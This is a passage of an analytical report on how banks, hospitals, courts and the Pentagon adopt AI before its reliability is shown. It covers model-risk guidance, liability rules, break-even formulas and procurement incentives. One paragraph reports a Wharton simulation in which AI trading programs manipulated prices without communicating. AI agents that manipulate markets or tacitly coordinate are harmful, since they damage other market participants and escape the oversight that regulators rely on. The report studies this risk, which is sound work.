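In the United States these steps come from guidance known as SR 11-7, which two bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued in April 2011. They and a third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced it on 17 April 2026.

The new guidance keeps validation, monitoring and controls, but banks should match their efforts to the risk. In its official notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC says it expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

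The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". They planned to ask banks for information about both but had not done so by July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that other kinds of AI remain covered. The guidance therefore applies to a credit score that a bank has back-tested for 20 years but not to a new chatbot that summarises borrowers' documents, even though the chatbot has less evidence behind it and so needs the checks more.

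The regulators have a case for leaving it out, because the old validation methods fit language models badly. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants said traditional validation could not continue in its current form as generative AI and agents spread. It has relied on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which nobody can fully do for a large language model.

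The UK applies the same model risk principles to AI as to other models. Banks and insurers told their regulator that they saw no immediate need for special AI rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Roundtable participants said that cautious risk departments may delay AI projects, but disagreed about whether so much caution was necessary. Model risk management therefore probably slows adoption, though there is no measure of how many bad systems it stops or how many good ones it delays.

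Firms also do not always follow their own procedures. In the 2026 British survey, 94% of firms had a company-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it has found at more than 200 companies.

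International rules are at an earlier stage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, found in 2025 that many of them had only begun to monitor AI risks, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025). In June 2026 the board, whose decisions are not binding, proposed 12 practices for financial firms, including human oversight and managing a model's performance, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026).

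Even thorough validation can miss risks that arise when firms' models interact, because it usually examines one firm's model at a time. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI agents at different firms could worsen market swings by reacting to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). 凤凰网 describes a Wharton business school simulation in which AI programs that traded with each other could manipulate prices without communicating. An ordinary back-test would not reveal either problem, because it uses fixed prices that don't react to what the model does.

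### Two reversals in customer service

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. In August the bank cancelled the cuts and apologised. It admitted that it had not considered everything relevant before deciding it didn't need the jobs.

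The bot may have handled its 2,000 calls well, but the bank was wrong to conclude from that number that its staff had less to do. The evidence supported using the bot alongside the existing staff, but not relying on it with 45 fewer people.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took longer to change course. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again but kept the assistant.

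Commonwealth Bank probably corrected its mistake within weeks because a phone queue is easy to notice. If a bot gives a customer wrong information about mortgage fees and the customer believes it, the bank might not find out for years.

### Does finance take more care because it bears its own losses?

A common explanation for finance's caution is that banks themselves lose money when they make mistakes, such as when an agent buys the wrong shares. The British survey partly supports this, since more firms let agents send messages to customers than planned to let them trade or make payments.

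But firms were just as reluctant to let agents approve outcomes for customers, even though the customer may bear much of the harm from an error. Legal risk may better explain this reluctance. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses someone credit has to be able to give the main reasons, and the reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that produced its decision.

Bearing the losses also doesn't guarantee that a firm will be careful. In August 2012 the US trading firm Knight Capital put faulty trading software into use and lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes, even though it had a strong financial reason to test the software properly first.

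Loan refusals are harder to reconcile with the theory. A lender that approves someone who doesn't repay loses much of the loan. A lender that refuses someone who would have repaid loses only the profit, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a home or start a business. Suppose a loan earns £600 if the borrower repays and costs the lender £6,000 if not. The lender breaks even at a default risk $p$ where

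$$600(1-p) = 6000p, \qquad p = \frac{600}{6600} \approx 9\%$$

The lender will therefore refuse applicants with a 10% risk of default, even though nine out of ten would have repaid. Refusing them is a business decision, not an error in the score. But an inaccurate score can also put a very safe borrower in this group, and the lender loses only £600 by not noticing the error.

The lender's back-tests won't reveal the mistake either, because someone who never got a loan can't repay it or default. A score can predict repayment very well on the loans a lender made and still be badly wrong about the people it turned away. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that US credit scores predict default less accurately for groups that lenders have historically underserved, mainly because their credit files contain less information.

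A lender could find out whether it is wrongly refusing people by approving a small random sample of those it would normally refuse, or by checking whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. The random sample would cost the lender money, because more of those borrowers would default, and much of the benefit would go to applicants. Lenders therefore have good reason to test their scores thoroughly for bad loans, but much less reason to test them for wrongful refusals.

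## When is it reasonable to adopt before reliability has been shown?

An institution can have good reason to use an AI system before anyone has shown that it is reliable, for example when the work is going badly without it or when staff can easily catch its mistakes. How reliable the system should be depends on how much harm its errors do. But an institution usually considers only the errors that harm it directly. Lenders, for example, have little reason to look for safe borrowers they wrongly refused.

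### The break-even point

Suppose an office is deciding whether to have an AI system draft its reports, with a person reviewing every draft. The decision depends on six quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that a draft is right.
- $B$ is the value of a right draft.
- $L$ is the loss from an error that nobody catches.
- $d$ is the share of errors that the reviewer catches.
- $c$ is the cost of the tool and the review for each draft.
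- $V$ is the net value of a report under present practice, after subtracting what the staff and their mistakes cost.

A caught error counts as worth nothing, since the office avoids the loss but still has no report. Adopting pays when

$$pB-(1-p)(1-d)L-c>V$$

which means that $p$ has to be higher than

$$\frac{V+c+(1-d)L}{B+(1-d)L}$$

With $B$ = \$100, $V$ = \$30 and $c$ = \$20, the break-even point varies a lot:

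| Loss from an uncaught error | Errors caught | Share of the loss the buyer pays | Break-even $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$200 | 90% | All | 58% |
| \$200 | 30% | All | 79% |
| \$10,000 | 90% | All | 95% |
| \$10,000 | 90% | 5% | 67% |

A mediocre system can be worth using if its errors do little harm and reviewers catch most of them, although buyers rarely know how many their reviewers catch. It can also be worth using if the alternative is poor. If nobody does the work at present, $V$ is zero and the 58% falls to 33%. The Pentagon's original case for Maven was partly like this, because analysts couldn't keep up with the drone footage.

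Expensive checking can make even an excellent system not worth adopting. If $c$ rises to \$70, a system that is always right only breaks even. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking limits deployment more than the frequency of errors does. By its reasoning, a tool that copies figures out of documents can be worth paying for even if staff check everything, because checking a figure is much quicker than finding it, but a tool for work that requires judgement is not worth paying for if checking its answer costs nearly as much as deciding from scratch.

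The formula simplifies what reviewers do. They may be able to fix a wrong draft in a minute, which would lower the break-even point. They may also reject drafts that were right. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a related rule for deciding which cases to send to a person, which accounts for both the reviewer's misses and false alarms.

Adopting can be reasonable even when $p$ is unknown. Suppose the office thinks the system is equally likely to be right 90% or 50% of the time. If errors are cheap and review is good, as in the table's first row, the office would gain \$38 per draft at 90% and lose \$10 at 50%. The average is a gain of \$14, so adopting is better than keeping the present practice. This works only if the office's guess is honest. Hospitals that based their guess on the information sheet for the first Epic Sepsis Model would have expected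 too much.

An average can also hide the tasks on which a system fails. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses a "blind" user, who has to commit to an AI system knowing its average reliability but not its reliability on the task at hand, as happens when an organisation tells everyone to use it by default. Suppose a system is right on 95% of simple reports and 55% of complicated ones, and half the reports are simple. If reviewers catch only 30% of errors, its average of 75% is below the break-even point of 79%, so a blind user should turn it down. A user who had tested the two kinds of report separately could adopt it for the simple ones, so better testing can lead to more adoption.

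### When other people pay for the errors

In the last row of the table, an uncaught error does \$10,000 of damage, but the buyer pays only \$500 of it. This lowers the buyer's break-even point from 95% to 67%, although the system and the harm are the same. A system that is right 80% of the time would leave the buyer \$20 per draft better off than its present practice does, but would do \$170 of net harm per draft once everyone's losses are counted. When outsiders bear the losses from errors, an institution can therefore harm others by acting rationally for itself, and its managers can truthfully report that the tool is financially worthwhile.

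The \$170 is calculated as if the staff's own mistakes harm nobody outside the office, but they often do. Adoption's effect on outsiders depends on whether uncaught errors become more or less common. When a system is right 80% of the time and reviewers catch 90% of its errors, 2% of its drafts contain an uncaught error. If 5% of the reports that staff write themselves contain errors just as harmful, outsiders would be better off with the AI. So an institution that doesn't pay for errors may also be too slow to replace a bad human practice.

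Buyers who bear little of the cost of errors also have less reason to pay for good review. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and more careful review would raise the share of errors caught from 30% to 90%. The extra review would catch errors in another 6% of drafts. If this saved an average of \$600 per draft across everyone affected, but only \$30 of that went to the buyer, the buyer wouldn't pay \$40 for the review. Individual reviewers face the same incentive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes shallow review as rational "even for someone who intends to be careful" when a missed defect seems to have only remote consequences.

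### Suing the military and its suppliers

People harmed by US military AI can rarely make the government pay. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some lawsuits against the government, but the U.S. Code's *§ 2680. Exceptions* rules out claims that arise in a foreign country or from combat in wartime. It also rules out claims about decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, even if the agency abused that discretion. The man who lost an arm near Barisha in Syria therefore could not have won damages under this act, even if he proved that he was a farm labourer. The military sometimes makes condolence payments, but these are voluntary.

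The military does suffer some of the harm from its errors. If the software misses a missile launcher, that launcher may kill the military's own soldiers, and a strike on the wrong vehicle wastes a weapon and can cause a scandal. But the military has a stronger financial and military reason to count the enemies its software misses than the civilians it mistakes for enemies.

Military suppliers have less protection from lawsuits than the military itself. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor carried out a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, and a wounded soldier sued the company for failing to supervise the bomber. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that federal law did not bar the suit, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor allegedly did. Under an earlier ruling that the court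 discussed, a supplier of military equipment is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about. This protection generally doesn't cover stock equipment or defects that the specifications didn't address.

A company that sells the Pentagon standard software might therefore be liable for a flaw in it. But the case was not about software, and a foreign civilian would face obstacles that an American soldier did not. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) also notes that Congress could pass a law to block such suits.

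Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors are likely to reconsider their prices. If they charge more for riskier products, the price the Pentagon pays, which is part of $c$ in the formula, will include some of the expected harm. Making the seller liable can improve the buyer's decision even when nobody can sue the buyer.

### Judges' immunity

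Judges are even better protected than the military. In Mireles v. Waco (1991), a lawyer claimed a judge had ordered police to use excessive force to bring him to court. The Supreme Court ruled that the lawyer couldn't sue the judge for damages even if the claim was true. Judges lose their immunity only if they act outside their role as judges or have no jurisdiction at all. Relying on an AI summary in a ruling is clearly part of judging, so a judge wouldn't lose immunity for it.

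Absolute immunity might not cover a judge's decision to buy the software. In Forrester v. White, the Supreme Court held that a judge who dismissed a probation officer was not performing a judicial act, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Signing a software contract looks more like a staffing decision than a ruling. But someone who lost a case because of an AI error would usually be complaining about the ruling rather than the purchase.

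It can be hard to sue the software's maker too. June Rodgers's son was killed, allegedly by a man whom a New Jersey court had released days earlier to await trial. She sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, the risk score the state used. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (on FindLaw), a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the score was not a "product" under the state's product liability law. The court reasoned that the foundation did not distribute the score commercially and that a formula is not like a tangible object. A startup that sells courts an AI clerk could use only the second argument.

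Judges have reputations to protect, and some have to win elections. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people with experience of AI in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One legal expert said that judges may avoid relying on AI because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" when they run for office. Only two of the 16 worked in law, so this is weak evidence about judges. Some errors also hurt a judge's chances in an election much more than others, because a released defendant who kills someone makes the news, while a harmless one who spends months in jail usually doesn't.

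### Malpractice and the hospital's share

Patients can sue hospitals and doctors, so hospitals bear more of the cost of errors. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) advises hospitals to weigh how likely errors are, how likely someone is to catch them, how much harm uncaught errors do, and how likely an injured patient is to get compensation. The first three correspond to $1-p$, $d$ and $L$, and the fourth helps determine how much of $L$ the hospital pays.

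Only 2% to 3% of patients injured by negligence file a claim, and about half of those receive any compensation, according to research cited in *Who Pays for Medical Errors?* (Mello, Studdert and colleagues, 2007). Mello and colleagues traced the costs, including lost wages and suffering, of 465 injuries caused by medical care in Utah and Colorado hospitals. The hospitals bore 22% of the costs, and most of the rest fell on patients, their families and insurers. If a buyer paid 22% of a \$10,000 loss in the example above, its break-even point would be 84%, compared with 95% if it paid everything. The data are from 1992 and leave out the cost of bad publicity, so a hospital's share today could be quite different.

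Compensation for AI errors may be even harder to win. Mello and Guha studied 51 court decisions on injuries involving software, in medicine and elsewhere, and found that patients struggle to win unless they can identify a specific defect. They also have to show that a doctor's decision to follow the software was unreasonable, which is difficult when a model works well for some groups of patients and badly for others.

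Contracts can also shift the cost of errors. In Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems, doctors followed a heart-screening program that had wrongly classified a young adult as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claims against the doctors go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence left the final decision to doctors. Mello and Guha think hospitals are in a strong position to bargain for the opposite arrangement, in which developers pay for errors in the model's output. That would put the cost on the company best able to fix the model.

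Many people expect fear of lawsuits to discourage doctors from using AI. A medical researcher interviewed by Yu and Talwalkar suggested that doctors who are liable for their patients won't want instructions from AI "unless they're going to take the liability away". But following AI may be legally safer than ignoring it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave 1,202 American adults a story about a cancer patient whom chemotherapy had harmed. They varied whether the AI had recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor had followed its advice. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale:

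| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors were rated 0.42 points higher for giving a dose when the AI had recommended it, whichever dose it was. German doctors, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint, also rated a doctor more favourably for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. Participants were judging a short story rather than a real case, but if real juries think the same way, a doctor who suspects that the AI is wrong takes a legal risk by overruling it, which could make review less effective.

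### Banks pay for more of their errors

A bank that trades with a bad model loses its own money, so the buyer's share of $L$ is close to 100% until the losses exceed what its shareholders have invested. Beyond that, creditors, the deposit insurance fund or taxpayers may pay. Bank supervisors try to make the bank bear some of the cost of this risk in advance, whereas a lawsuit usually comes only after someone has been hurt. For example, the Basel Committee's back-testing rule can require a bank with a bad model to hold more capital, which is expensive.

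Supervision has little effect on errors that don't threaten the bank, such as refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Consumer law covers some of these errors, but applicants first have to suspect that the bank made a mistake.

### Blame falls on the nearest person

When an institution does face blame, it may be able to shift that blame to whoever was operating the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

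Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Yet news reports concentrated on human error. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber.

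The law sometimes assigns responsibility in this way from the start. A 2018 Japanese government notice defined medical AI as a tool and left final responsibility for diagnoses with the doctor, according to *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*. That is fair if the doctor has the time and information to disagree with the AI. If a hospital gives its doctors more patients because of AI, they have less time to check its output and are still blamed for the errors they miss. The same would be true of an analyst with about a minute to approve each target.

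### Learning by using, or waiting

Some things about a system only become clear once people use it. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), the economist Nathan Rosenberg called this "learning by using". Airlines, for example, had to fly jet engines for years to find out how long they could run between overhauls. Early use also gives staff practice and produces data. Maven's quick improvement in the Middle East came partly from updates the team made there.

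Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that waiting has value when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on its way. An investment that looks profitable today may still be a mistake, because making it gives up the chance to decide later with that information.

The office that expects its AI system to be right either 90% or 50% of the time can use both arguments. Suppose it needs 1,000 reports a year for five years, and that a year of either testing or use would show which figure is correct. Ignoring interest and the cost of the test, its options compare like this:

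| Choice | Gain if right 90% of the time | Gain if right 50% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit for all five years | \$190,000 | −\$50,000 | \$70,000 |
| Test for a year, then decide | \$152,000 | \$0 | \$76,000 |
| Start now, and cancel after a year if it does badly | \$190,000 | −\$10,000 | \$90,000 |

Committing to the system makes money on average, but waiting makes more. The office does better still with a pilot it can cancel, because it gets the benefits a year earlier than by waiting and risks less damage than by committing. Riverside County's \$10,000 trial of an AI clerk is roughly this kind of pilot.

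The result changes if the system replaces staff, because to cancel it the office would have to hire and train people again. If that costs more than \$28,000, testing first is the better choice. Commonwealth Bank could cancel its job cuts within weeks, but after a year many of those workers would probably have found other jobs. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that once giving a task entirely to AI becomes the cheapest choice, it stays so as long as AI's costs, including its risks, don't rise relative to people's. But this result assumes that switching costs almost nothing. When switching is expensive, an institution also has to consider whether it could switch back if it has misjudged the AI's risks.

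A pilot has this advantage only if someone records the errors. Otherwise the office won't know that it should cancel, and the figure is again the \$70,000 from committing for five years. *The Checking Problem* warns that a pilot tests only one of four properties that matter if it just checks that the system answers correctly on a typical document. Running the same document three times and checking that the cited passages exist would test two more at almost no cost. Dependence on a system can also make it harder to test, as Wong and colleagues found with the Epic Sepsis Model.

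Even a pilot that the buyer can cancel may do permanent harm to someone else. A hospital can switch off a bad alarm after a year, but a patient may already have died because of it. For high-stakes uses, it therefore makes sense to run the system silently first, as the Boston hospitals did with the sepsis model, or to test it on cases that judges have already decided. Neither method shows how staff behave once they rely on the system, so a small live pilot is still useful afterwards. By then the institution has a measured $p$ to put into the formula, though it still has to estimate $d$.

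## How do buying rules and budgets reward early adoption?

An office may want to know how reliable an AI system is before depending on it, but it has to buy the system under rules and budgets that other people set. The institution usually decides what it needs, selects a supplier, tests the product, signs a contract, and later renews the contract or lets it lapse. At each step, staff could ask how often the system is right, but they often have more to gain from buying quickly or cheaply.

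### Products nobody asked for

Agencies sometimes acquire AI without first identifying a need for it. The General Services Administration, which does much of the US government's buying, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that nobody had requested. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found this case in a review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), agencies can get upgrades faster this way, but the contracts may lack terms about AI. Without a written purpose for the chatbot, an agency also has no basis for deciding what it must get right to pass a test.

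Hospitals get much of their predictive AI in a similar way, as part of the patient-record software they already own. A hospital only has to switch on the record vendor's sepsis model, but to use another company's, it has to find the money, connect the model to its records and get it past the security staff. In 2021 the reporter Casey Ross wrote in the health news outlet STAT that the record vendor Epic had also given hospitals financial incentives to use its algorithms. Bundling saves a hospital the same effort whether the model is good or bad, which may help explain why hundreds of hospitals installed the first Epic Sepsis Model.

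Budgets also put a deadline on the decision. Much of a US agency's money expires at the end of the fiscal year, so an office that spends the year testing a product may no longer be able to pay for it. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal agencies spent almost five times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week before it. The IT projects they paid for that week also got lower quality ratings. Agencies' money still expires, though the data is older than generative AI.

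### Thirty days from release

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has unusually explicit rules favouring speed. In a memorandum of 9 January, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department's chief AI office to arrange with vendors for users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models (Department of War, 2026).

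Read literally, the rule requires vendors to enable deployment within 30 days, but it doesn't force units to change models each month. It still gives a fast vendor an advantage over one whose model the department has had time to test. The memo's only other primary criterion is "model objectivity", which means that ideological tuning must not stop a model from answering truthfully. A model could meet both criteria and still summarise intelligence reports badly.

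Newer models are usually better, so a buying rule that favours them will often favour reliability too. But on the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. A new model may also fail on different cases from the old one, whose mistakes staff have learned to catch.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of a tool for drafting memos but not of one for picking targets, and he did not distinguish between such uses. He ordered the same measures of speed for all seven of his priority projects, including both the GenAI.mil chatbots and AI agents for "kill chain execution".

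In June President Trump extended the push to the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) called for national security staff to get the most advanced models "without delay" and gave agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

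But Trump's memorandum is stronger on testing than Hegseth's. It requires agencies to ensure their AI is reliable, and it gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. These were due on 3 October, the same day as the faster buying procedures, but they then had to be reviewed before publication. Agencies that met every deadline could therefore start buying under the faster procedures before the test methods were published. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object that the memorandum names no office to do the work and directs no money to it. They also write that it requires deployment within a month, but that rule comes from Hegseth's January memorandum.

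### When the seller supplies the test

The evidence that a model works often comes from the company selling it. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon relies on vendors' own benchmarks. Most British financial firms rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances, and the company Learned Hand tests its own AI clerk for accuracy.

Epic's figures for the second version of its sepsis model matched the results of outside researchers, but not for the first. A hospital that saw only the two information sheets could not have told which one to believe. A vendor chooses the data and decides what counts as a correct answer, and it may lose sales if it publishes a bad result.

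Buyers can struggle to evaluate AI by themselves. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they had trouble setting criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise. Officials at the government's standards institute said that well-defined, universal tests of AI don't exist yet. Guidance from the White House budget office encourages agencies to test AI before they award a contract. For independent tests, it recommends data that the vendor can't see and that resembles what the system will process in use. Vendor figures most often mislead because the vendor measured something other than the buyer's task, and such a test would catch this.

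### Licences for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration agreed to government-wide deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged \$1 per agency for a year's access to their chatbots, and Google charged 47 cents.

Such low prices remove one reason to examine a product closely, because almost any tool would look worth \$1. GAO's review includes two tools that agencies dropped or rejected because of cost. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a program that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The Army rejected a proposal for targeting software that would have cost about \$300,000 per combat vehicle per year, or more than \$500 million a year for the fleet.

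The licence is a small part of what a tool costs. If 1,000 employees each spend ten minutes a day checking a chatbot's answers, at \$50 an hour, the checking costs about \$1.9 million over 230 working days. Any errors they miss add to that cost.

A nearly free licence also gives an agency a good opportunity to run a pilot. The General Services Administration is testing the performance of leading models before it awards multi-year contracts for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies. It also plans to pay by use instead of by licence, since it doesn't expect most employees to use the platform much. An agency that spends the cheap year building its work around one company's chatbot, without testing it, will be in a weak position when the price goes up.

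### Is testing a blocker?

Hegseth's January memo orders the Pentagon to "eliminate blockers" to data sharing, contracting, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. This could mean removing obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of test sites, or treating testing itself as an obstacle. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second meaning.

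A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. It therefore can't waive the law requiring major weapons to complete operational tests before full production. But a chatbot is not a major weapon, so the rules for testing it probably come mostly from the department's own policies, which the board can waive.

Congress included nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the 2026 defence law, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many speed up adoption, while others require standards and policies for evaluation. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a framework for the Pentagon's programme managers, covers both the 30-day rule and the law's binding requirements, since managers have to satisfy both.

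Kane and Chaudhry report that by August the department had missed the deadlines for three things the law authorised: a place to test AI safely, a team to evaluate it and a committee to oversee it. It had also missed Hegseth's July deadline for first demonstrations of the priority projects.

### Fewer people to oversee weapons tests

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an independent office that judges whether new weapons work before troops get them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. He wrote in his order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that some of the office's work was redundant and hindered rapid deployment of the best systems. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog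 warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save \$300 million a year and that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled.

The office has since got some posts back. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the numbers, from which the last row follows:

| | Before | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 (May 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the office's oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
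| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The workload per post nearly doubled even though the list shrank by a third. The office also lost senior staff who had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that quotes GAO's findings.

Military Times (2026) reports that some of the 92 programmes removed from the list had finished their tests, merged with others or ended, and that the office decided it no longer needed to oversee the rest. Their removal therefore doesn't mean that they escaped testing. The gap in oversight is bigger in a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition, where the office covered only 15 of about 110 active efforts in February 2026. The office's staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires.

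Staff also told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO did not identify a weapon that had failed because of this. The figures don't show how much AI testing the Pentagon lost, because the list covers all kinds of weapons and the armed services run their own tests with or without the central office's oversight.

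More staff would solve only part of the problem. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies did not fully follow good practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025).

### Three people for responsible AI

The Responsible AI Division of the Pentagon's chief AI office is supposed to speed up adoption by giving people good reason to trust AI systems, through assessment, testing and monitoring. By February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI at that time, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*.

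According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises the same report, the council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026 the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan, and the office thought it was unlikely to fill the empty posts during its current restructuring.

The armed services and defence agencies are supposed to carry out most of these tasks themselves, so three people were not responsible for checking 378 systems. GAO surveyed ten services and agencies about one AI system each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases the respondent said no requirement for the system matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and in three the respondent was unsure whether anyone would continuously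 monitor the outputs. GAO warns that its ten cases don't represent the whole department.

### What the contract leaves out

The contract determines what a buyer can do if the system works badly. The Pentagon first funded Maven without documented requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. Officials told GAO they then couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliveries. They now add performance requirements to follow-on contracts, and have tested several vendors' products under small contracts before making larger purchases.

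The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also had deadlines to meet, so it used an existing contract to buy an AI tool for drafting disaster plans. The contract limited the terms FEMA could add, so the agency couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

Hegseth's memo also requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model. The government reasonably objects to letting a software company decide how the military may fight, but the rule makes no exception for restrictions a vendor might impose because its model isn't reliable enough for the job. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the rule favours the vendors with the fewest restrictions while the Pentagon lacks the capacity to check what any of them deliver.

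### What earns a renewal

In his memo, Hegseth orders the AI office to measure how much people use each system and how it affects the mission. Future funding will depend mainly on those two measures. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

"Mission impact" could include reliability if someone counts the wrong answers and assesses their consequences. Usage is much easier to count, but it can be high for a system that is often wrong. Mistakes can increase usage, since a chatbot that needs three attempts to answer a question receives three prompts instead of one.

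Agencies can also renew contracts without recording what users learned. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions missing from its training images. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem, and FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026.

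None of the four agencies systematically recorded lessons from its AI purchases. The Department of Veterans Affairs recorded none from the suicide-prevention program it dropped, even though it was buying other AI for the same purpose. Without such records, the next buyer has to start again with the vendor's figures.

### The case for buying quickly

Slow buying also does harm. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to authorise it as secure. Kane and Chaudhry estimate that one authorisation takes 12 to 18 months, but Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, found no data on approval times in public or internal government sources. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a range of months or years.

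If approval takes 15 months and a vendor releases a new version every four months, the approved model will be three or four versions old when staff first use it. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known software problems were "sitting on the shelf" waiting for authorisation. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that even an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new.

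These are good arguments for faster security reviews but weaker ones for skipping accuracy tests. A security review checks whether software endangers the network, while an accuracy test checks whether it gives correct results. Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to speed up the reviews and keep the accuracy tests as a separate check.

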